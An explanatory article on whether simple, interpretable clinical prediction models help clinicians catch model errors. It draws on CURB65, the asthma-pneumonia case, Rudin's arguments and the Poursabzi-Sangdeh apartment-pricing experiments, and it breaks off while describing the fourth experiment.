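# Whether simple, interpretable models improve clinical decisions or hide errors from clinicians

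## Clinical prediction models and the errors clinicians are asked to catch

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the chance that the patient has a particular disease now, or will suffer a particular event, such as a heart attack, within a stated time. Doctors and nurses use the estimate to help decide whom to test, treat, admit or send home. According to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025), researchers publish thousands of these models every year, but most are unfit for clinical use because their developers used too few patients or poor methods, or barely tested them on new data. Of the 606 models in one review that predicted the course of Covid-19, 545 were at high risk of bias.

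Models that reach the clinic still make mistakes on some patients. Many researchers and regulators think clinicians will catch more of these mistakes if they can see how the model works. Others doubt it, and in some experiments people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing when it was wrong.

### From a points score to a deep network

The simplest models fit on a card. CURB65, a score for adults in hospital with pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, puts the risk of death within 30 days below 3% for a score of 0 or 1 and above 15% for 3 or more. It advises doctors to consider sending the low scorers home and keeping the high scorers in hospital.

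A regression model works in much the same way with finer weights. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). The CRASH calculator for head injuries uses logistic regression. Riley and colleagues report that it gives one hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an uncertainty interval from about 48% to 69%.

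Other models have no formula a person could work out by hand. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, sells a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its first version was a regression, and its second combines many small decision trees. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on every adult in their hospitals, with a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Deep neural networks are even harder to follow. They take in the pixels of a mammogram or a photograph of a mole, and their output depends on so many internal numbers that nobody can trace it by inspection.

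In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict risks for inpatients and 55% used it to help read medical images.

A risk estimate describes how often an outcome should occur in a group of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025) explain that if a model gives many patients a 15% risk of dying within 30 days, about 15 in every 100 of them should die within that time. Statisticians call this agreement between predicted and observed rates calibration.

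Someone has to set a threshold for acting on a predicted risk. British family doctors decide whether to offer a statin using QRISK, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years, and *Making predictions under interventions* gives the cut-off as 10%. *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* distinguishes decision rules, which tell the clinician what to do next, from decision aids, which only inform a discussion with the patient. In the usual arrangement, according to the philosopher Thomas Grote (*The Allure of Simplicity*, 2023), the clinician sees the model's output, makes the final diagnosis and then decides on treatment with the patient. The clinician is therefore the last person who can stop a wrong output from reaching the patient.

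### Simple, transparent, explained

People who argue about interpretable models often conflate three things: how simple the model is, whether users can see its inner workings, and whether a separate method explains its outputs afterwards.

A simple model has few inputs and a form that is easy to state. A transparent model is one whose inputs, weights or rules the user can see. CURB65 is both, since anyone with the card can see the whole model. But a simple model can also be a black box, meaning that the user cannot see or cannot follow its working. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) created one in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by hiding the weights of a two-input formula from some participants in their experiments on apartment prices. FRAX, a popular fracture risk calculator, is a near equivalent in medicine. It uses a short list of facts, some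 entered as yes-or-no answers, but the details of its algorithm are not public, according to *An enhanced Fracture Risk Evaluation Model (FREM) using national health data*.

The code for QRISK3, the current version of QRISK, is public, but the model has many more inputs than CURB-65, and no doctor could calculate a score in their head. Public code also does little to help a doctor who sees only the final percentage on a screen.

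Some models are interpretable by design, which means people can follow how the model itself reaches its output without a second model to explain it. Simple scores are interpretable in this way, and so are some large models. Grote's main example is a complex neural network for mammograms, by Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues, that has the case-based reasoning of radiologists built into it.

A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation after a black-box model has made its prediction. The method doesn't change the model. For an image, the explanation is often a heat map colouring the regions that most affected the output. Suppose a network labels a mole as melanoma and the heat map highlights the mole's lower left edge. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the network used it, but cannot tell whether it did. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances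 trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) call this the interpretability gap. The highlighted region might also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark that happened to appear alongside melanoma in the training images, and the network could have used that instead.

### An invented score and two patients

A hypothetical score for adults who come to an emergency department with a chest infection has four items. A total of 0 or 1 means a 1% risk of death within 30 days, 2 or 3 means 5%, 4 or 5 means 14%, and 6 or more means 30%. The hospital's rule is to admit patients with 4 or more points, observe those with 2 or 3 for some hours, and send the rest home.

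| Item | Points | Mr Adams, 78 | Ms Brandt, 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 or more breaths a minute | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 90 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| New confusion | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 0 |
| Estimated risk of death | | 14% | 1% |
| Suggested action | | Admit | Send home |

Mr Adams is old, breathless and otherwise stable, like the patients the score's developers had in mind. A clinician who follows the score would admit him to hospital, which is the right decision.

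Ms Brandt had chemotherapy ten days ago and has very few white blood cells left, so an infection that most people her age would recover from could kill her within days. If one in five patients like her dies after going home, the score's estimate is twenty times too low. The arithmetic is correct, but the score has no item for a weakened immune system.

The score can make this mistake and still be well calibrated, so a test on the whole group would not detect it. For example, among 1,000 patients with a total of 0, five might be in Ms Brandt's position, and one of those five might die. If the other 995 have a risk of 0.9%, about nine of them will die. That makes about ten deaths in 1,000, which matches the 1% risk the score predicts.

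Real scores have gaps too. CURB65, for example, does not include blood oxygen. *Performance of the CORB (Confusion, Oxygenation, Respiratory Rate, and Blood Pressure) Scale* found that a score that included oxygen was better at predicting which pneumonia patients would need a ventilator, while CURB65 was better at predicting death, the only outcome its developers meant it to predict. Any short score will leave something out, so in practice it matters who notices when the missing item is important.

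### Where someone could catch the mistake

One chance to catch an error is a model review, in which experts inspect the whole model before the hospital adopts it or while it is in use. A cancer specialist who reads the four items might ask about patients on chemotherapy, and the hospital could then add an item or stop using the score for these patients. That one correction would protect all later patients. But reviewers have to think of the missing item themselves, which is harder than spotting a wrong one. Researchers reading a pneumonia model, for example, found a wrong entry that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.

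Reviewers who have a model's list of inputs can notice that one is missing without seeing the weights. The *2024 Royal Australian College of General Practitioners and Healthy Bones Australia guideline* on osteoporosis notes that FRAX, a fracture risk calculator, leaves out falls, an obvious cause of fractures, and that its algorithm is not open. It still recommends FRAX, partly because researchers have validated it in several populations, and adds that clinical judgement remains essential.

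That last phrase leaves the problem to the clinician, who has the other chance to catch it. The emergency doctor can see both Ms Brandt and her score of 0. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to know about her chemotherapy, realise that it matters and that the score leaves it out, and then act against the score. All of this has to happen again for the next such patient, perhaps when the doctor is tired. But doctors can also notice things that no committee foresaw. NICE relies on this check when it tells clinicians to use CURB65 together with their own judgement, because other illnesses or pregnancy can affect the score.

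Seeing the model's four items lets a doctor notice that chemotherapy is not among them, but it might also lead the doctor to focus on those items instead of the patient's history.

Reviewers checking a model need to know how it behaves across all patients, while a clinician using it needs to know whether to believe one result. Chanda and colleagues make the same distinction for skin cancer, where analysis across a whole set of images suits quality control of a network, but a doctor making a diagnosis needs an explanation of the particular lesion. Evidence that experts can find faults by reading a model therefore does not show that clinicians will notice them in a single patient's result, and review may still be useful even if clinicians miss them.

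### What studies measure

Researchers test these claims by giving people cases together with a model's output and recording what they do. For a risk estimate it can be hard to say that the model was wrong, since a patient with a true risk of 1% does sometimes die, so experimenters prefer cases with a known answer, such as a biopsy result. The main outcomes are these:

- Simulation is a person's ability to predict what the model will output for a given case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues scored it as |*m* − *u*ₘ|, the gap between the model's prediction *m* and the person's guess at that prediction.
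- Deviation is |*m* − *u*ₐ|, the gap between the model's prediction and the person's own final estimate.
- Error detection means noticing that the model is wrong on a case and moving away from its output.
- Over-reliance means following the model's advice when it is wrong.
- Wrongful override means rejecting the model's advice when it is right. Many researchers call it under-reliance.

A doctor who knows the invented score by heart can predict its 1% for Ms Brandt with zero simulation error and may still send her home. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal reason why someone can predict a model's output yet miss its errors. It treats the true answer and the model's answer as separate functions of the case, with an error wherever they differ. An explanation drawn from the model can teach a person the model's function, but it can reveal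 the errors only if the person also has some knowledge of the task, such as what chemotherapy does to the immune system.

A small deviation from the model's estimate is good only if the model is right. The score's 1% for Ms Brandt is wrong, so a doctor whose final estimate is 2% (a deviation of one percentage point) has missed the error, while one who settles on 18% (17 points) has caught it. Deviation also doesn't measure how far the model moved the doctor's estimate. To measure that, experimenters ask for an estimate before and after the advice, then divide the change by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. A doctor who starts at 15%, sees the score's 1% and settles on 5% has moved 10 points out of a possible 14, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.71. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to be pulled towards a number they have already seen.

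Definitions of over-reliance also vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for incorrect advice. Under this stricter definition, a doctor who would have sent Ms Brandt home without the score did not over-rely on it. Whichever definition a study uses, its over-reliance rate means little without a measure of how often people wrongly override correct advice. A doctor who admitted every patient would never wrongly send someone home because of the score, but would admit many patients who could safely have gone home.

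Reported trust in a tool and liking for it don't show whether it improves decisions. Both are measured by questionnaire, and both can rise while decisions stay the same or get worse. Explanations tend to raise trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found an increase in 24 of 33 assessments, and it counted effects on diagnosis separately. Dermatologists in a study by Chanda and colleagues also trusted the system more when it gave explanations. But extra trust helps only when the model is right. If trust rises equally on all cases, clinicians wrongly override the model less often but also follow its errors more often. Stated confidence can also differ from behavior. In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people reported more confidence in a transparent two-input model than in an eight-input model whose workings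 were hidden, yet followed it no more closely.

Researchers disagree about how to protect patients from a model's mistakes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose argument Grote sets out, holds that consequential decisions call for models that people can follow, because explanations added to a black box may misrepresent how it works and the black box need not be more accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hold that designers have to test with users whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes, since it can make them less likely to do so. The philosopher Alex John London, also in Grote's account, holds that a model, like a drug, should be adopted on evidence that it works, preferably from randomised trials, whether or not anyone can follow how it works.

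## The case for choosing simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build a model people can follow, rather than explain a black box afterwards, when a wrong prediction could damage someone's health or take away their freedom. She doubts both the explanations of black boxes and their accuracy advantage, and argues that people can find and repair errors in a model they can read.

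Rudin calls a model interpretable if its developers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people in the field know. For tables of patient data, this often means using few inputs, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. For images, interpretability means something else. She does not require every model to be simple, and she defends some neural networks.

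### Why Rudin distrusts explanations

Rudin writes that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong." If an explanation matched a black box in every case, it would be a readable version of the same model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients is wrong about the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell which patients those are.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but be wrong about the reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race can imitate a score that doesn't use it. Heat maps can explain just as little. For one photograph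 of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Still, an imperfect explanation can expose a fault. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in some images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the state of the patient's lungs. She grants that either an explainable or an interpretable model would have revealed this. Grote also thinks heat maps are useful for spotting glaring cases of this kind. Unfaithfulness is therefore a good reason not to trust an explanation of one patient's result, but the explanation may still help reviewers find faults in the model.

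### What a reader can find in a simple model

Complicated models give people more chances to make mistakes when they enter the data. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If staff mistype 1% of them, Rudin calculates, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error. (The figure is about 73% if the errors are independent, against 4% for a score with four items.)

People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. Ms Brandt's doctor could see from the points how heavily the score weighs other dangers, which gives some idea of how far to raise her estimate. This part of Rudin's argument is about a person deciding a single case, and she supports it with reasoning, not an experiment.

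Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth", at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. Her theoretical argument is that when data is limited, many different models usually predict almost equally well. She calls this collection of models the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. She offers this as a likely explanation, not a proof, and points out that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data.

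Finding the simple model can take a lot of computing. One method looks for the model that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model).

The number λ sets the penalty for each rule in the model. At λ = 0.01, another rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. A search using this kind of penalty produced a three-rule model that predicts reoffending from age, sex and past offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS in data from one Florida county.

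Rudin suggests a legal rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepts that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies out of useful work. Neither version settles what a hospital should do when the black box is more accurate.

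### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

The best-known example of a repairable error comes from a US project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model on pneumonia patients' records. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the project aimed to predict each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program produced a list of readable rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying of pneumonia.

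Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted most pneumonia patients with asthma immediately, some straight to intensive care. People with asthma also pay attention to their breathing and tend to seek help early. Fast, aggressive treatment had lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

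The rule was therefore correct about patients who received that treatment, but the project's aim was to use the predictions to decide who should get it. A hospital that sent asthma patients home as low risk would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this, because the patients in the test data had received the same care. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model even gets a higher test score for reproducing such patterns. This is the strongest argument for reading a model before using it. The same pattern would be useful to an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under usual care, so someone has to compare the patterns in the model with the hospital's intended use.

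The researchers were sure that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what other errors it had. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, which could lead the network to rate them as low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had the same asthma error, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

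### How a generalized additive model shows the error

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used a generalized additive model. Like logistic regression, it adds up a contribution from each input, but the contribution can follow a curve of any shape instead of a straight line. Their version also allows for pairs of inputs that act together:

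g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

- *y* is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, so its expected value E[*y*] is the probability of death, *p*.
- g converts the probability into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which contributions can be added.
- β₀ is the baseline. For these patients it is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%.
- *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the amount that input *j*, such as age, adds or subtracts. Anyone can read it off a graph.
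- *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) is a further adjustment for two inputs together, such as age and cancer, which the researchers draw as a heat map.

For example, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else about the patient raises or lowers the risk, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85. The formula 1/(1 + e^0.85) converts this total to a 30% risk of death.

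The model consists of 56 graphs, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs that the fitting program selected from 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma graph drops below zero for patients with asthma, so a reader can see at once that the model treats asthma as protective. An expert can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a graph does not bias the predictions overall, because the researchers centred each one so that its average contribution across the training patients is zero.

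Deleting the graph only makes the model ignore asthma. For the model to treat asthma as a danger, an expert has to choose a positive number for it. The records are little help in choosing that number because they mostly show what happens to asthma patients who get prompt treatment. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data before fitting the model doesn't solve the problem either. Related inputs, such as wheezing, could then pick up some of the pattern, where a reader would be less likely to recognise it.

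The graphs also revealed problems that people on the 1990s project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected the same cause as for asthma. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered all normal rates as 0.

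### Who found the asthma error

Researchers found the asthma error while inspecting a whole model before anyone used it, when they had time to consult doctors. This is good evidence for model review, although the error was easy to spot. As Caruana says, nobody needs a medical background to question a rule that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

Reviewers can miss problems even in readable models. The 1990s team had both the rules and the logistic regression, yet did not recognise the problem with chest pain. Caruana says this was because the rule program had produced no rule about it. Other patterns are visible but hard to judge. In the newer model, risk jumps at 67 and again at 86. The researchers wondered whether retirement explained the first jump and whether the second arose because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump might also be an artefact, and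 they couldn't tell from the graph.

A doctor with one asthma patient would find it much harder to notice that the model wrongly treats asthma as protective. The doctor sees a probability of death that is somewhat too low but not obviously absurd. Caruana and colleagues suggest listing the terms for each patient, from the one that raises the risk most to the one that lowers it most. The asthma term would come towards the end of a list of 56, and a short list of the main risk factors would omit it. For a second model, which predicts readmission to hospital and has more than 4,000 terms, the researchers print the top six for each of three patients. They explain clearly what these terms might mean, but they report no test of whether clinicians who see such a list catch wrong predictions.

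The doctor might well admit the patient anyway, knowing that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. That knowledge would then have protected the patient, and it could have done so even if the model were a black box.

### A less accurate model that doctors use

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) defend interpretable models even when they are less accurate. They reply to Alex John London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because less accurate predictions put patients at risk.

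Hatherley and colleagues' central point is that a prediction helps a patient only through what clinicians do with it. Doctors may reject a system they don't understand, however accurate it is. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and the paper cites research that links it to expertise and to systems that seem opaque. So even if doctors' preference for readable models is a prejudice, it gives designers a reason to build them. Doctors may also want different things from a tool. In an interview study, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves, and one said it didn't have to be very accurate.

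An example with invented numbers shows how the less accurate model could lead to more right decisions. Suppose that doctors working alone make the right decision for 750 of 1,000 patients, and that they are as likely to follow each model when it is wrong as when it is right.

| For 1,000 patients | Black box | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 920 | 880 |
| Doctors follow the model | 500 | 800 |
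| Final decision is right | 835 | 854 |
| Doctors follow a wrong output | 40 | 96 |

The readable model leads to 19 more correct decisions. But doctors also follow more than twice as many wrong outputs, because the model makes more mistakes and doctors trust it more. The benefit comes entirely from doctors using the model more, so this kind of argument can justify choosing a readable model without evidence that anyone notices its errors.

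The case for simple models also depends on doctors following them more often than black boxes. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people pricing apartments did not follow the readable model more often, though they were not experts judging patients. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate model may do better in some cases, and they agree that black boxes could bring substantial benefits to medicine.

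### What clinicians say they want

In a survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and colleagues, 88% preferred explainable AI, but *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* notes that the survey did not ask them to give up any accuracy for it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that when members of the public on UK citizens' juries had to choose between the two, 86% to 92% preferred accuracy in healthcare.

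Many clinicians' views seem closer to the jurors' than to Rudin's. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads heart tracings. Most did not particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its result as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor wanted "to know less", because staff were already overwhelmed with information. A few valued explainable algorithms, partly as a way to learn a system's weaknesses.

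Clinicians also disagree about simple rules. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed 11 Dutch clinicians two kinds of post-hoc explanation and a model made of short rules. The clinicians tended to prefer a bar chart of the most influential inputs, which they could take in at a glance. One said the rules made a prediction more "believable", but two of the ten who discussed them thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot. Only one clinician said developers should always start with simple models. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, however, specialists who run heart-lung machines during surgery preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or a counterfactual example.

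*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies, most of them about post-hoc explanations, and found that hospital staff mainly use explanations to check a model's output. In one study, dietitians looked at the factors behind a malnutrition score when they already doubted it. In several studies, clinicians were more willing to accept a prediction or an explanation that agreed with what they already believed. Explanations used this way help a doctor who is already suspicious, but doctors may never check a wrong prediction that seems plausible.

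The 14 critical-care experts interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* particularly valued explanations in complex or unfamiliar situations. In those situations, they may also be least able to tell whether an explanation makes sense.

### Interpretable without being simple

Grote defends interpretable models on more limited grounds. He thinks opacity matters when it interferes with something medicine needs, such as knowing whether a model will work in another hospital or helping clinicians make good decisions with it. He distinguishes strong interpretability by design, which means choosing a simple form such as a regression or a decision tree, from moderate interpretability by design, which usually means combining a deep network with parts that people can follow.

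Grote doubts that a regression or a tree can replace a deep network where the network performs extremely well, as with medical images, so he puts more hope in moderately interpretable models. One example is the mammography network by Barnett and colleagues. Radiologists first marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images. The network derives typical examples from these, and the training process penalises it for relying on irrelevant parts of the image. It then highlights a region of a new mammogram and estimates the chance of cancer by comparing that region with the stored examples. A radiologist can judge whether the two look alike.

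As Grote says, it is not known whether this helps radiologists catch errors. He also asks why an attention map built into a network's last layers should be more faithful than one added on top. If there is no good answer, Rudin's distinction between interpretable models and explained black boxes is hard to make for images, though it remains clear for a points score.

Grote's defence of interpretable models depends on how well they perform. If they were much less accurate than opaque models, hospitals would have to weigh the loss of accuracy against the risks of opacity. He would rather have a model that people understand reasonably well and that works steadily in different settings than one that does brilliantly under some conditions but can go badly wrong under others.

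Citing Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, he also notes that people have trouble detecting glitches even in quite simple interpretable models, because they have too much information to take in. He takes this as a reason to be cautious about post-hoc explanations, but it counts against his own proposal, because the people in those experiments were looking at the weights of the model itself.

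## The case that showing a model's workings hides its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested what changes when users can see inside a model. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, and published the final version in 2021. They recorded their hypotheses before running each experiment. For the first, they recorded no prediction about who would catch more mistakes, because someone who understands a model might spot its errors more easily or might just follow it more. They suspected that understanding would help. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

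### One formula shown in four ways

For the first experiment, the team recruited 1,250 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, days on the market, maintenance fee, distance to the subway, and distance to a school.

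About 250 people worked without a model. The other 1,000 had the help of a linear regression and were split into four groups of about 250. The model used either two inputs or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Those who did not see the weights still saw arrows from certain facts into a box labelled "model", so all four groups knew which inputs it used.

The two-input model was

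price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-input model kept these numbers and added weights for the other six facts. Each model explained 82% of the variation in prices. With one exception (apartment 11, discussed below), the researchers used only apartments that both models priced the same to the nearest $100,000. If the eight-input model had predicted prices better, people might have followed it more for that reason. Because all four groups saw the same apartments with the same predictions, any difference between the groups had to come from how the model looked.

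Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then priced twelve more without feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Ten of the twelve were ordinary. The other two had too many bathrooms for their size and always came last, because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it fail.

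### What two extra bathrooms do to the price

Apartment 12 has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The researchers invented it, since their data contained no strange apartment for which both models made the same large mistake. The two-input model prices it like this:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The same apartment would come to $816,000 with one bathroom. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, although they take up space that is scarce in a small apartment.

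A weight of $350,000 per bathroom can make sense, because apartments with more bathrooms usually have more of everything else, and the weight probably reflects some of that. The formula overprices apartment 12 because it adds the same amount for each bathroom whatever the rest of the apartment is like. The eight-input model includes bedrooms, but it also adds up separate contributions, so it overprices the apartment by about as much.

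Ms Brandt's doctor had to know about her chemotherapy and remember that the score left it out. The people pricing apartment 12 had every fact they needed on the screen and only had to notice that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom. Psychologists call a related situation the broken leg problem. A formula may predict very well whether people go to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list medical examples, including an aid that sorts heart attack patients by three yes-or-no facts, although the hospital collects 16 others on admission.

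### People who saw the weights corrected less

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The table gives each group's average results.

| | Two inputs, weights visible | Eight inputs, weights visible | Two inputs, weights hidden | Eight inputs, weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's price | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
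| Deviation from the model, ordinary apartments | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
| Error against the real price, ordinary apartments | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |
| Estimate for apartment 12 (model: $1.5 million) | $1.48 million | $1.38 million | $1.36 million | $1.25 million |
| Same apartment, second experiment (model: about $150,000) | $146,000 | $136,000 | $132,000 | $122,000 |

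People who saw the two weights were by far the best at simulating the model, as the researchers had predicted. But people who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw none, which suggests that a fully visible model can still be too complicated to work out in your head.

The researchers also expected people to follow the visible two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input one on ordinary apartments, but they found no significant difference. On the ten ordinary apartments, people without a model were off by $331,000 on average, people with a model by $232,000 to $248,000, and the two-input model itself by about $178,000. Having a model made people more accurate, but on average they would have done better still by accepting its price.

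Accepting the model's price for apartment 12 was a mistake. People who saw the model's weights estimated the price at about $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.3 million for people who did not. The researchers predicted the same pattern for the second experiment and found it.

All four groups did badly, though. Even the lowest average, $1.25 million, is more than $400,000 above the formula's price for the same apartment with one bathroom. People without a model gave lower estimates than any of these groups, so seeing the model's number seems to have raised the estimates in all four. Seeing the weights made this worse, but it also happened in the groups that didn't see them.

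Apartment 11 gave a mixed result. It was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-input model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-input model $1.1 million. Seeing the weights did not reliably change how far people deviated from the model's price in either experiment. The researchers suggest that a second bathroom was perhaps not unusual enough to make a difference. But in both experiments, people who saw the weights made less accurate estimates of the actual sale price.

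These two findings are compatible because deviation measures how far an estimate is from the model's price, not whether it is higher or lower. If the model gives a price of $1.2 million, estimates of $1.0 million and $1.4 million both deviate from it by $200,000, but the first is $351,000 above the real price and the second is $751,000 above it. Error against the real price is therefore the better measure of whether someone corrected the model's mistake, and by that measure the results for apartments 11 and 12 agree. People without a model also priced apartment 11 more accurately than people with one, which shows that having a model can do harm.

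### Estimating first and seeing the model later

The third experiment reversed the order. Its 999 participants priced all twelve apartments on their own before they learned that there was a model. Then they went through the apartments again, with their first estimate still on the screen, saw the model's price without having to guess it first, and gave a final estimate.

This order allowed the researchers to measure weight of advice, which is common in research on how people use other people's opinions:

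weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

- *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, before the advice.
- *u*₂ is the person's final estimate.
- *m* is the advice, in this case the model's price.

The result is 0 for someone who ignores the advice, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway towards it and 1 for someone who adopts it. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so the researchers left those cases out.

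Suppose the model prices an apartment at $1.5 million and two people both give final estimates of $1.3 million. Both deviate from the model by $200,000, but the model influenced only one of them. That person started at $1.0 million and moved $300,000 out of a possible $500,000, a weight of advice of 0.6. The other started at $1.3 million and stayed there, a weight of 0.

With this order, seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. People who saw them corrected the prices of apartments 11 and 12 about as well as people who did not. Perhaps making their own estimates had led people to look properly at each apartment. But the researchers had also dropped the guess about the model's price, changed which number stayed on the screen and cut the practice from ten apartments to three, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these changes mattered.

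A pilot study had shown why people needed to finish all their first estimates before seeing the model. In the pilot, participants priced one apartment, saw the model, revised their estimate and went on to the next. People who could see the two weights soon gave first estimates close to the model's price before seeing it, apparently because they had learned the formula and were using it. The researchers call this a potential benefit of simple, transparent models, and it is one when the model is right. But when the model is wrong, an estimate made "independently" may already contain its mistake. The same could happen to a doctor who knows a pneumonia score by heart.

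Showing a model's weights has no consistent effect on how closely people follow it, although the paper's summary suggests a tidier result. In the third experiment, the researchers had planned to compare the visible two-input model with the hidden eight-input model, and the weights of advice were similar, at 0.64 and 0.60. But an analysis in the appendix compares everyone who saw the model's weights with everyone who did not. Both groups that saw them averaged 0.64, the groups that did not averaged 0.55 and 0.60, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.001). In the first experiment, people who saw the weights strayed slightly further from the model on ordinary apartments. The argument by Hatherley and colleagues depends on doctors following readable models more closely, so the third experiment supports it a little and the first does not.

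The researchers also told one group that the predictions came from a "human expert". This group followed the predictions about as closely as people who saw the same ones from a model whose workings were hidden.

### A warning about the layout

For the fourth experiment, the team recruited 800 people and used only the two-input model. Half of the participants saw its weights. The researchers also varied whether participants got a warning when a strange apartment came up. The warning was a red message that pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. Again, nobody had to guess what price the model would predict.

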